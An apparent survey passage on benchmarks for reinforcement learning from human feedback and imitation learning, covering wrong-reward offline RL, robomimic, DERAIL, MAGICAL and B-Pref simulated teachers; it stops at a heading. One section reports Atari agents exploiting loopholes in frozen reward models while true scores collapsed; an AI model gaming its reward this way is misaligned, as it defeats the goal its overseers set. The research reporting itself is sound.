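Shin and colleagues kept the tasks with a degradation above 20 per cent. Five of the 17 datasets passed: the first four in the table and a kitchen task for a robot arm. The threshold is a judgement call, since Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) used 25 per cent in an earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, which would exclude HalfCheetah-random on the 2023 figures.

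AWR's behaviour with a zero reward follows from its formula. For each recorded state, the algorithm estimates V, the average return that followed. It then trains the policy to predict the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

weight = exp((R − V)/β)

where R is the return that actually followed the action and β is a constant. Actions that turned out better than average get more weight. If every reward is zero, then R and V are zero too, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and the algorithm simply copies the recorded actions. This is behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning.

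A constant positive reward adds some information if the recordings differ in length. Suppose that after one action the robot stayed up for ten more steps, and after another it stayed up for six. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, V is 8. If β is 2, the weights are e and 1/e, so the algorithm gives the first action about seven times the weight of the second. It therefore learns to avoid falling, although every step earns the same reward. This fits the Hopper results, where training with the average reward worked better than training with zero reward on all five datasets, and better than training with the true reward on four.

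Some of the table is less convincing. Shin and colleagues say that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data. But on Hopper-expert, AWR reached only 571.7 with the true reward and 617.2 with the average one, compared with the D4RL expert's return of 3,234. Because AWR did badly with both rewards, this result can't show whether the reward matters. The table also lists a degradation of 16.7 per cent for a second kitchen task, which should be zero because the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. Neither problem affects the maze results, where the gaps are very large.

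OPRL's results show why the choice of tasks matters. Shin and colleagues used labels from a scripted teacher and rescaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true reward. On Hopper-medium, the version that asks about the clips on which several reward models disagree most scored 93.6, but the average reward scores about 104 on the same scale. On Maze2D-umaze, the same version scored 93.5 and the average reward only about 13, so there the comparisons did teach the agent something. The paper reports that choosing questions by disagreement beat random questions on all five selected tasks, but in its table random questions did better on the traffic task, by 110.1 to 89.0.

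The paper also proposes new tasks in which one set of recordings serves several goals. In an open maze, the data show an agent moving between random points, and people can teach it to circle clockwise or anticlockwise. No trivial reward could produce both behaviours. In a pole-balancing environment, 1,000 recordings of random actions were enough to teach the agent to balance the pole or to spin it in either direction. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the data, and for 111 steps after training. In a pilot study, all six participants taught the agent to circle anticlockwise.

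### Survival instinct

Copying the data can explain why a policy matches the recordings, but not why it does better. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline RL with a wrong reward often does better than both the recorded behaviour and behavioural cloning. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL's locomotion data and on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. For the wrong reward, they used zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. On Hopper, the negated reward penalises moving forward and staying upright, but agents trained on it often hopped well and stayed up longer than the policies that had produced the data.

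Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of two things. One is pessimism: offline algorithms assume the worst about actions that are missing from the data, or stay close to the recorded behaviour. The group prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem from the one it was given:

maximise the return under the supplied reward, while never leaving the situations and actions that the data cover

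They call the resulting tendency a survival instinct. It concerns the long run, since an action that is common in the data may still lead to states the data don't cover. If the supplied reward is zero, staying within the data is the only goal left.

The other factor is a bias in how people collect data. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens after a fall, and a policy trained to stay close to the data has to stay upright. In hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. The paper's small grid world has the same bias, since recordings stop when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches a key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, but behavioural cloning did not.

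The explanation also predicts where wrong rewards should fail, and the experimental results mostly match. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so survival is unrelated to speed, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better there than behavioural cloning. The 2.5 per cent on HalfCheetah-medium therefore looks like simple imitation, whereas on Hopper survival helps as well. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d mix many levels of skill, so an agent can stay within the data while behaving well or badly, and wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. Results also depended on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d, while two algorithms with provable pessimism, ATAC and PSPI, did well wherever longer recordings were much better than shorter ones.

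The two papers disagree on Hopper-medium-replay. Shin and colleagues' table lists its degradation as zero, but Li and colleagues found that the reward mattered. The likely reason is that AWR made poor use of the true reward, reaching about a third of the expert's return. A list of suitable tasks chosen using one algorithm may therefore be wrong for a better one. On expert data, results from the stronger algorithms support Shin's claim, since all five reached expert level with wrong rewards on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

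Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a number for a dataset's bias:

bias = J* / (J* − J_min)

J* is the best possible return, and J_min is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, the bias is 5 when J_min is 80 and 1 when J_min is 0. With ATAC, hopper-expert and walker2d-expert have an infinite bias, because even the worst of the wrong rewards gave a return as high as the estimate of J*.

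Both papers suggest that varied recordings, preferably made for many different purposes, are best for comparing ways to learn from human feedback. Hopper-medium is a poor choice because a useless reward model could still get a good score on it.

### Tuning on the hidden score

Even on a well-chosen task, the researcher can still see the reward hidden from the learner. The BASALT organisers illustrate the danger with an imaginary researcher called Alice, who is training an agent to imitate a set of demonstrations. She suspects that some of them hurt the agent's performance, so she removes one at a time, retrains the agent and checks the hidden reward. If the reward goes up, she leaves that demonstration out. The learner never receives the reward, but Alice has used it to choose the learner's data. She couldn't do this on a real task that has no reward function.

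Some of Alice's improvement may also be luck, because scores vary from one training run to the next and she keeps only the changes that happened to help. Shah suspects that researchers overestimate methods of learning from human feedback in this way, since they tune their settings on the true reward.

Ordinary development work is a lot like what Alice does. Ibarz and colleagues describe several ideas they tried and abandoned, including phasing out the imitation part of training, which raised the score on Enduro but lowered it on games such as Montezuma's Revenge. They also discovered by accident that if they blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's own games, the agent's score fell to zero on the games that relied most on demonstrations. None of this is improper, and it is useful that they reported it. But a team working on a task without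 a score would have had to find the same problems by watching the agent play, and might have settled on a worse method.

D4RL's rule of tuning on some datasets and reporting results on others reduces the role of luck, but researchers still have the advantage of a score to tune on.

### What hidden rewards are still good for

The strongest argument for hidden rewards is the cost of human judges. If each of the 16,000 agents in the survival-instinct experiments played 50 test episodes, as the paper's protocol requires, a formula scored about 800,000 episodes. No group could have paid people to watch that many, so the study needed a hidden reward. A formula's scores are also repeatable, whereas Shah and colleagues, who prefer human judges, concede that different people won't give exactly the same verdicts on the same videos.

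A score that doesn't depend on the reward model can also reveal failures that don't show up in the predicted reward. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. Christiano's group saw something similar on Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies.

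With a hidden reward, researchers can also work out why an agent did badly. Ibarz and colleagues consider four causes: the reward model fits the labels badly, the agent fails to maximise the predicted reward, people mislabel clips, or people want something different from the game's designers. Plotting predicted against true reward showed that the models trained on scripted labels were reasonably accurate on most games, which made the first cause unlikely. They then gave the scripted teacher a known rate of mistakes to measure the effect of mislabelling alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, mislabelling hurt performance a lot, but the annotators' dislike of dying also contributed.

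## Demonstration datasets and tests for imitation learning

Imitation learning needs no reward during training, but it needs demonstrations, and researchers have often taken these from programs. They train an agent on the task's true reward, record what it does and use the recordings as expert demonstrations. A method that copies such an agent well may still copy a person badly. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) count both people and programs as teachers, and complain that the field has no standard way of evaluating its methods.

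### Agents and people as demonstrators

A trained agent usually acts on what it observes at that moment, so it does similar things in similar situations. People also act on what they remember, and they pause. If somebody stops to think before hitting a nail, the recording contains many steps of doing nothing and only a few of hitting the nail, all in the same situation.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, measured how much the source of the demonstrations affects the choice of method. They trained more than 500,000 agents by adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator's output serves as the reward, and varied over 50 design choices. For two D4RL tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with the Adroit hand, they had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a person.

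The best choices depended on whether the demonstrations came from an agent or a person. The reward formula log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour is the expert's, worked best with the agent's demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) was better with the person's. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped with agents' demonstrations and hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also called for smaller discriminators and stronger protection against overfitting. Orsini and colleagues conclude that testing only on synthetic demonstrations, which is very common, may favour algorithms that perform poorly with human demonstrations.

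Two tasks are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and some of the difference between human and synthetic data may come from a mismatch in length. The person decided when the task was finished, so the demonstrations vary in length and some last more than 200 steps, while the agent's episodes always last exactly 200. The agent therefore can't match the demonstrations perfectly. Orsini's group suspect that −log(1 − D) works better in this situation because it corresponds to a finite penalty for doing something the expert never did, whereas the other formula's penalty is infinite.

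### Robomimic

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, made a broader comparison. Their benchmark, robomimic, has five simulated tasks for robot arms:

- Lift: pick up a cube
- Can: move a drinks can into a bin
- Square: fit a square nut onto a rod
- Transport: use two arms to fetch a hammer, hand it over and put it in a bin
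- Tool Hang: assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it

To make the machine-generated data, the group saved an RL agent at intervals during training and recorded 300 episodes from each saved version. Most versions never succeeded, and the last few succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time. These data cover only Lift and Can, because the RL algorithm couldn't solve the other tasks. For the "proficient-human" data, an experienced operator typically gave 200 demonstrations of a task, steering the simulated arm with a smartphone. For the "multi-human" data, six operators gave 50 each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On Can, the inexperienced pair took 304 steps on average, compared with 143 for the experienced pair.

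The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that receive the objects' exact positions. "Cloning with memory" is behavioural cloning with a recurrent network, which takes recent steps into account. The offline RL algorithms, BCQ and conservative Q-learning (CQL), also receive a reward for completing the task.

| Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
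| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Lift, one operator | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Transport, experienced operators | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Tool Hang, one operator | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift, six operators | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 |
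| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Transport, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

BCQ beat both kinds of behavioural cloning on machine-generated data. On human data it matched them on Lift and did worse on every other task. Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline RL algorithms are excellent at learning from flawed machine data but much worse with flawed human data. Their figures support this for BCQ but not for CQL, which did worse than plain cloning on machine data too. They tuned CQL mainly on the machine data for Lift, because it did so badly on the harder human datasets.

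The machine and human datasets also differ in size and in how often the demonstrations succeed. The machine data for Can contain 3,900 episodes, many of them failures, while the human data contain 200 or 300 demonstrations. Offline RL is useful for telling good behaviour from bad, which helps less when nearly every demonstration succeeds. The group's Can-Paired dataset provides some evidence that this isn't why offline RL does poorly on human data. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a failure in which the arm throws the can out of reach. The reward distinguishes the two, yet BCQ succeeded only 44.7 per cent of the time and CQL 6 per cent. Plain cloning, which doesn't use the reward and copies the throws as readily as the successes, reached 64 per cent, and cloning with memory reached 70. When trained on 100 good demonstrations of the same task, cloning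 with memory was nearly perfect.

Poor demonstrations did not always do harm. On Square, adding 100 demonstrations by the inexperienced pair to 100 by the experienced pair lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent.

All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because the group tested each policy in the simulator every 50 epochs of training and reported the best result. When they instead used the final version, or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, success fell by a relative 10 to 100 per cent. On a real robot arm they had to use the final version, which they trained by cloning with memory on 200 real demonstrations per task. The policies succeeded in 96.7 per cent of trials on Lift, 73.3 per cent on Can and 3.3 per cent on Tool Hang.

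### Shared human recordings

Researchers had already begun to share human demonstrations for video games, because results were hard to reproduce when each group recorded its own players. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) collected gameplay from volunteers through a website. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) recorded the gameplay and eye movements of four people in a laboratory, and *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) recorded Minecraft players on a public server. The table lists these datasets with two from robotics.

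| Dataset | Size | Demonstrators | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Grand Challenge | 5 games, 2,367 episodes, about 45 hours | web volunteers of mixed skill | studying how the quality of play affects imitation |
| Atari-HEAD | 20 games, 7.9 million actions, 117 hours | four amateur players | learning from gaze as well as actions |
| MineRL | six tasks and open-ended play, over 60 million steps | Minecraft players, in 1,002 sessions | learning long tasks with less practice |
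| Adroit human data in D4RL | 25 demonstrations per task | a person controlling a simulated hand | testing offline RL on a small amount of human data |
| Open X-Embodiment | over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot | many robotics laboratories | training one policy for many robots |

Kurin and colleagues tested whether agents learn more from better players. On Q*bert, random actions scored 162, an agent that learned from all the recordings scored 146, and one that learned from the top 5 per cent scored 545. On Space Invaders and Video Pinball, random actions beat even the agent trained on the top 5 per cent. Selecting better players helped, but in most games the agent was still very weak.

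Zhang's group tried to improve the recordings themselves. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at Atari's normal speed of 60 frames a second, a recording pairs each action with a frame about 17 frames after the one the player reacted to. In one example from Breakout, the player sees the ball and moves left, but the ball has already gone past, so an imitator learns to move left after missing it. In *Atari-HEAD*, the game therefore waits at every frame until the player presses a key. With time to think, players matched or beat the world record on several games. The training data is cleaner, but it no longer shows how people play at normal speed.

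The MineRL server recorded the messages between each player's computer and the game, so researchers can replay a session with different graphics or camera positions. It paid players in-game currency according to the reward they earned. In open-ended play, which has no reward function, it paid them for their time, to avoid steering them towards an artificial goal. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) supplied these recordings to its entrants.

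Open X-Embodiment began in 2023 as a pool of existing robot datasets converted to a common format. Its data is far more varied than robomimic's, but it is more a training set than a benchmark, because no single simulator can be used to score a policy on all those robots.

Robomimic is still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline RL method, learns from the 900 multi-human demonstrations of Lift, Can and Square, and also reports results on LIBERO and Meta-World, two other collections of robot-arm tasks. *RoboTron-Mani* (2024) uses the same three robomimic tasks among five simulated benchmarks. Both leave out Transport and Tool Hang, the tasks on which the 2021 methods performed worst. Synthetic demonstrations are also still in use. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce extra demonstrations for adversarial imitation.

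### DERAIL and tests of single faults

When a method fails at Tool Hang, the cause could be the images, the precision the task demands, the demonstrations or a bug. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of very small tasks to make such causes easier to find. They compare the tasks to unit tests, with which programmers check one part of a program at a time, and they designed them on three principles:

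- Isolation: each task tests one ability or one known fault.
- Parsimony: each task is as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and many algorithms can attempt it.
- Coverage: together, the tasks check a wide range of abilities and faults.

RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm accounts for chance. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or it can take a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The safe route is better on average, but the best single outcome comes when the shortcut succeeds, because the agent reaches the goal a step sooner.

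Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring rewards from demonstrations, assumes that a demonstrator produces each sequence of events with probability proportional to exp(return). In effect, it assumes that the demonstrator can control chance outcomes. As Freire and colleagues expected, the method did badly on RiskyPath, while a later version that handles chance correctly did well.

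### Termination bias

Another fault affects adversarial imitation. The original algorithm of this kind is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, 2016), and the problem arises in three steps:

1. A formula turns the discriminator's estimate D into a reward. With −log(1 − D) the reward is never negative, and with log D it is never positive.
2. When an episode ends, the software stops adding up rewards. This is the same as giving a reward of zero for ever after.
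3. An agent with positive rewards therefore gains by prolonging the episode, and an agent with negative rewards gains by ending it.

The Hopper agent with a constant reward of log 2 gained in this way by staying upright. If the reward had been log D, the same untrained discriminator would have produced −0.69 at every step, and falling at once would have maximised the agent's return.

Kostrikov and colleagues show with an example that training the discriminator doesn't necessarily remove the bias. An expert goes from A to B and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Under the reward −log(1 − D), a fully trained discriminator gives the step back to A a reward of zero, because the expert never took it, but each step from A to B earns 0.69 and the last step earns 1.10. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one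 before, the detour has a return of 2.44 and the expert's route only 1.78, so the agent earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

The same happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, an agent using −log(1 − D) failed completely. The group then added an artificial "absorbing" state after the end of every episode, for both expert and agent. The discriminator learns a reward for this state too, so if the expert finishes early, finishing early becomes attractive to the agent. With this change, the agent learned the task.

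Orsini and colleagues also found the bias in their large study. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) far outperformed the other formulas in the tasks where better behaviour makes episodes last longer, and the lead disappeared once they added one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues, however, that the absorbing state doesn't handle cases where an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

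DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks test for the bias directly. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out after ten steps, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Two of them, from the software libraries *imitation* and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third, by Justin Fu, did the reverse. Two groups could therefore test different implementations of GAIL on the same task and reach opposite conclusions about the algorithm. On Hopper, the bias of the first two would be mistaken for successful imitation.

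Preference-based RL had a different problem with EarlyTerm. The implementation compared clips of equal length, and every step in a task earns the same reward, so the reward model could learn nothing from the comparisons. It kept its random starting values, and the agent's performance ranged from random to perfect depending on the run.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and exploration

In Branching, the agent has to make ten correct choices in a row between two options, and one mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Each training run had 500,000 steps, or at most about 50,000 attempts, so random play would find the goal roughly 50 times. Algorithms given demonstrations could copy the route and tended to do well. The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, which learns from comparisons, had lower returns.

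Freire's group think it explores too little because the comparisons come from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent happens to reach an excellent state halfway through training, the reward model has not been trained on that state, so its prediction there is more or less random, and probably lower than for a fairly good state it has been trained on. The agent learns to avoid the excellent state, so nobody gets the comparisons that would correct the mistake.

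They tried three changes:

- Training the policy more slowly, so that its behaviour stays varied for longer, helped only modestly on Branching.
- Taking a random action 10 per cent of the time while recording clips for comparison helped more. On every task, this version did about as well as the original or substantially better.
- Giving the agent a bonus for behaviour that was rare in earlier comparisons also helped on Branching. But it did badly at following a curve and at walking to a goal on a large grid, probably because the agent explored too much.

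Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations in a task called InitShift, where the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always goes right, to the best leaf. The learner starts on the left branch, which appears in none of the demonstrations. Every algorithm that relied on demonstrations failed, and some did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good. The preference learner succeeded because it could compare the outcomes reachable from the left branch.

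### MAGICAL and the demonstrator's goal

InitShift is a very small version of a common problem. Researchers usually test an imitator in the setting where they recorded the demonstrations, so it can score well by repeating movements without having learned their purpose. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) changes the setting between training and testing.

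MAGICAL has eight tasks in a flat world, where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. In one task it has to arrange all the blocks in a line, and in another it has to push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's. People give all the demonstrations of a task from a single starting scene, which the designers chose to rule out obvious misunderstandings. The researchers then test the policy in that scene and in up to seven kinds of altered scene, with changes to the objects' positions, colours, shapes or number, or to the friction and the strength of the motors. All episodes of a task have the same length, so the time at which an episode ends gives no hint about the goal.

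Each agent learned from ten demonstrations. Each score is an average over the tasks, on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (a perfect demonstrator).

| Test scene | Cloning | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| same as in the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| positions shifted by up to 5 per cent | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| different shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| different colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| entirely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

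In the odd-colour task, the agent drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. Agents sometimes froze when faced with a new colour. Training one network on all the tasks lowered GAIL's score from 0.72 to 0.37 even in the original scene, though it might have taught the network that colours and positions can vary. A view centred on the robot helped. With a fixed view of the whole workspace instead, GAIL's score on new layouts fell from 0.22 to 0.03.

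A low score doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood the goal. The networks were trained from scratch on one scene, so an agent might fail because it can't recognise a yellow block or steer from an unfamiliar position. The separate tests help narrow down the cause but don't settle it. If the agent freezes when the colour changes, that looks like a failure of perception, while repeating the same arc shows that it had learned little besides a movement.

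### Small tests or realistic ones

DERAIL's main advantages are speed and clarity. The group could train each algorithm 15 times on each task, try a correction and see which abilities it improved or damaged. For example, the bonus for rare behaviour raised the score on Branching and lowered it on the large grid. A robot task would have combined these effects in one success rate.

A fault found in a tiny task may or may not matter in a large one. Termination bias clearly does, since Kostrikov's group found it with a robot arm and Orsini's group found it on standard locomotion tasks. The evidence on exploration is weaker. Freire and colleagues expect poor exploration to limit preference learning elsewhere, but Christiano's agents nearly matched ordinary RL on simulated robots with 700 comparisons, so poor exploration can't be a serious obstacle everywhere.

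Rankings of methods transfer even less well. Plain cloning was close to random on two of DERAIL's tasks, following a curve and sorting a list, and Freire's group suggest that cloning generalises worse than methods that learn a reward. In robomimic, cloning with memory was the best or joint best of the four methods on every human dataset except Tool Hang, where plain cloning did best. A developer can reasonably use DERAIL to find bugs and robomimic to choose between methods. The reverse would be risky, because DERAIL contains no human data. Programs supply its demonstrations, which are optimal or nearly so, and its comparisons come from the true reward. It therefore can't reveal the problems with pauses, mistakes and uneven lengths that Orsini's and Mandlekar's groups met when they used recordings of people.

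## Simulated teachers and how they differ from people

Most experiments on preference-based RL replace the person with a scripted teacher. The simplest kind picks whichever of two clips has the higher true return. Whether the results hold for people depends on how closely people's answers match the scripted teacher's, and a few small studies have compared them.

### Why researchers replace the person

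Researchers use simulated teachers mainly because a program answers instantly and is cheaper than a person. A single training run on *B-Pref*'s robot-arm tasks uses up to 20,000 comparisons. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds for each comparison, so 20,000 would take a person 17 to 28 hours, and ten runs would take ten times as long. Researchers can't reuse the answers in the next run, because the clips show the agent's own behaviour, which is different each time.

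When the teacher is a program, researchers can also measure success with the same formula that generates its answers. They cannot do this with a human teacher because, as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody can look up the reward function that a person has in mind.

Before *B-Pref*, researchers mostly used error-free scripted teachers, although Ibarz's group had also tried one that made mistakes at a fixed rate. Lee's group considered human feedback ideal but too slow for a benchmark, so for *B-Pref* they wrote a simulated teacher that can err in several ways and tested how well algorithms cope with each.

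### The SimTeacher algorithm

The program, SimTeacher, has five settings: two thresholds, a rationality constant β, a discount γ and an error rate ε. For each pair of clips it goes through four steps:

1. Skip. If both returns are below the first threshold, it drops the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. Tie. If the returns differ by less than the second threshold, it calls the clips equal.
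3. Choose. Otherwise it picks one of the clips at random, with the probability below.
4. Slip. With probability ε, it reverses the choice.

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β D(A)) / (exp(β D(A)) + exp(β D(B)))

D is a discounted return in which the reward at the clip's last step counts in full, the reward one step earlier is multiplied by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. RL algorithms usually discount later rewards instead. When β is 0, the program picks either clip with equal probability. As β grows, it picks the clip with the higher D more reliably. When β and γ are both 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes.

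*B-Pref* uses six versions of the simulated teacher. Oracle is always right, and each of the other five differs from it in one way, so researchers can see the effect of each fault separately.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Thresholds | What it imitates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | none | a perfect judge |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | hesitation between similar clips |
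| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | none | pressing the wrong key |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | skip only | refusing to compare two bad clips |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | tie only | calling similar clips equal |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | none | remembering mostly the end of a clip |

Suppose one three-step clip has rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1.7. Oracle prefers the first, by 2 to 1.7. Myopic prefers the second, because it multiplies the reward of 2 by 0.9 for each of the two steps that follow it, which gives 1.62. The effect is much stronger in longer clips. In a 50-step clip, the length *B-Pref* uses for walking robots, the last ten steps have about 65 per cent of the total weight and the first 25 have about 7 per cent.

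Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same setting can produce different error rates on different tasks. If two clips have returns of 5 and 4, Stoc picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but it widens the gap to 10, and Stoc then picks the worse clip only about once in 22,000 questions.

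This matters for *B-Pref*, which has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward formulas for all four. The maximum reward per step is 1 for walking and 10 for the arm. Suppose one clip is better than another by 2 per cent of the maximum at every step. Over 50 steps of walking, the returns differ by 1, and Stoc picks the worse clip 27 per cent of the time. Over 25 steps with the arm, the clip length *B-Pref* uses there, the returns differ by 5, and Stoc picks the worse clip 0.7 per cent of the time.

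Lee's group noticed the problem with scale when they set the thresholds for Skip and Equal, and made those adapt:

threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × current policy's average return

For an agent with an average return of 400 over 1,000 steps, the Skip teacher's threshold for a 50-step clip is 2. The threshold rises as the agent improves, reaching 4 when the average return is 800. However, β stays at 1 for every task, so differences in Stoc results between tasks partly reflect the units of the reward.

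Mistake and Stoc differ in which pairs they get wrong, as well as in how many. Suppose clips A, B and C are ranked from highest return to lowest. Mistake picks the better clip of any pair 90 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90 per cent preference for A over B implies a gap in return of ln 9, or about 2.2, and the same goes for B over C. The gap between A and C should then be about 4.4, and A should be preferred to C 98.8 per cent of the time, but Mistake still picks A only 90 per cent of the time. Cao's group make the same point in general terms, that no reward function can explain a mistaken teacher's answers because the teacher is wrong about easy pairs as often as about hard ones.

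### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

*B-Pref* compares two learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt on PPO, a newer RL algorithm. PEBBLE, from Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), adds two ideas to make better use of each answer.

One is to let the agent explore before anybody answers a question. At the start of training the agent moves at random, so the clips show little that a person could sensibly compare, and the answers teach the reward model little. Ibarz's group had dealt with this by supplying demonstrations, which are expensive. PEBBLE instead gives the agent an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

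intrinsic reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states visited so far)

In *B-Pref*, this phase lasts 10,000 steps. The early clips then show more varied behaviour, and choosing between them conveys more about the goal.

PEBBLE's second idea is to reuse old experience, recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. The algorithms that Christiano's group used learn from recent behaviour and then throw it away. This makes them fairly robust when the reward model changes during training, but they need a great deal of experience. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores everything the agent has done and trains on it repeatedly. Without the recalculation, the stored rewards would go out of date. If the reward model first predicted 0.8 for a crouching step and then, after more comparisons, 0.1,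 SAC would go on learning from the 0.8.

### Results on B-Pref

The four tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping a puck into a hole with the arm. For each combination of task, teacher and algorithm, Lee and colleagues trained ten agents and averaged the middle half of the results, so that a few lucky or unlucky runs wouldn't distort the score. They divided the agents' true return by the return of agents trained with ordinary RL on the true reward. For the arm tasks, they used success rates instead of returns.

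PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, and much better with the robot arm. Lee's group gave PrefPPO the exploration phase too, to make the comparison fair. The difference therefore comes from SAC and the recalculated rewards, and does not measure the value of exploring first.

Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, the teachers that never give a wrong answer, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. This is probably because Oracle picks a clear winner even when two clips differ by a tiny amount, and the reward model has to treat that answer like any other.

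Lee's group also tested a version of Christiano's allowance for random answers, using the two-legged robot and the Mistake teacher, but found only marginal gains.

Cao and colleagues later tested noisy teachers on the button task, where ordinary RL with the true reward succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. PEBBLE succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time with a Stoc teacher. MRN, another method for learning from comparisons, succeeded 16.0 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and 2.3 per cent when 15 per cent were. The algorithms and training lengths differed, so these results don't show exactly how much worse mistakes are than the Stoc teacher's hesitation. The MRN results contrast with the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, where a similar rate of human mistakes had little effect on most games. The damage from a given error rate evidently depends a lot on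 the task and the method.

*B-Pref* also tests ways of choosing which questions to ask. On the four-legged robot, Lee's group compared four approaches:

- picking pairs at random
- picking pairs about which the reward model is unsure, either because several copies of it disagree or because one copy gives both clips a similar chance of winning
- picking pairs that differ as much as possible from one another
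- combining uncertainty with variety

Choosing the pairs for which the model's predictions were most uncertain worked best. Choosing for variety was no better than choosing at random, and slower to compute. With the Equal teacher, the uncertain pairs produced more ties than the others, yet the agents achieved higher returns. A tie on an uncertain pair seems to be more useful than a clear answer the model could have predicted. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

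Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task, so all these results depend on the hidden score for both tuning and evaluation.

### Labels for the Preference Transformer

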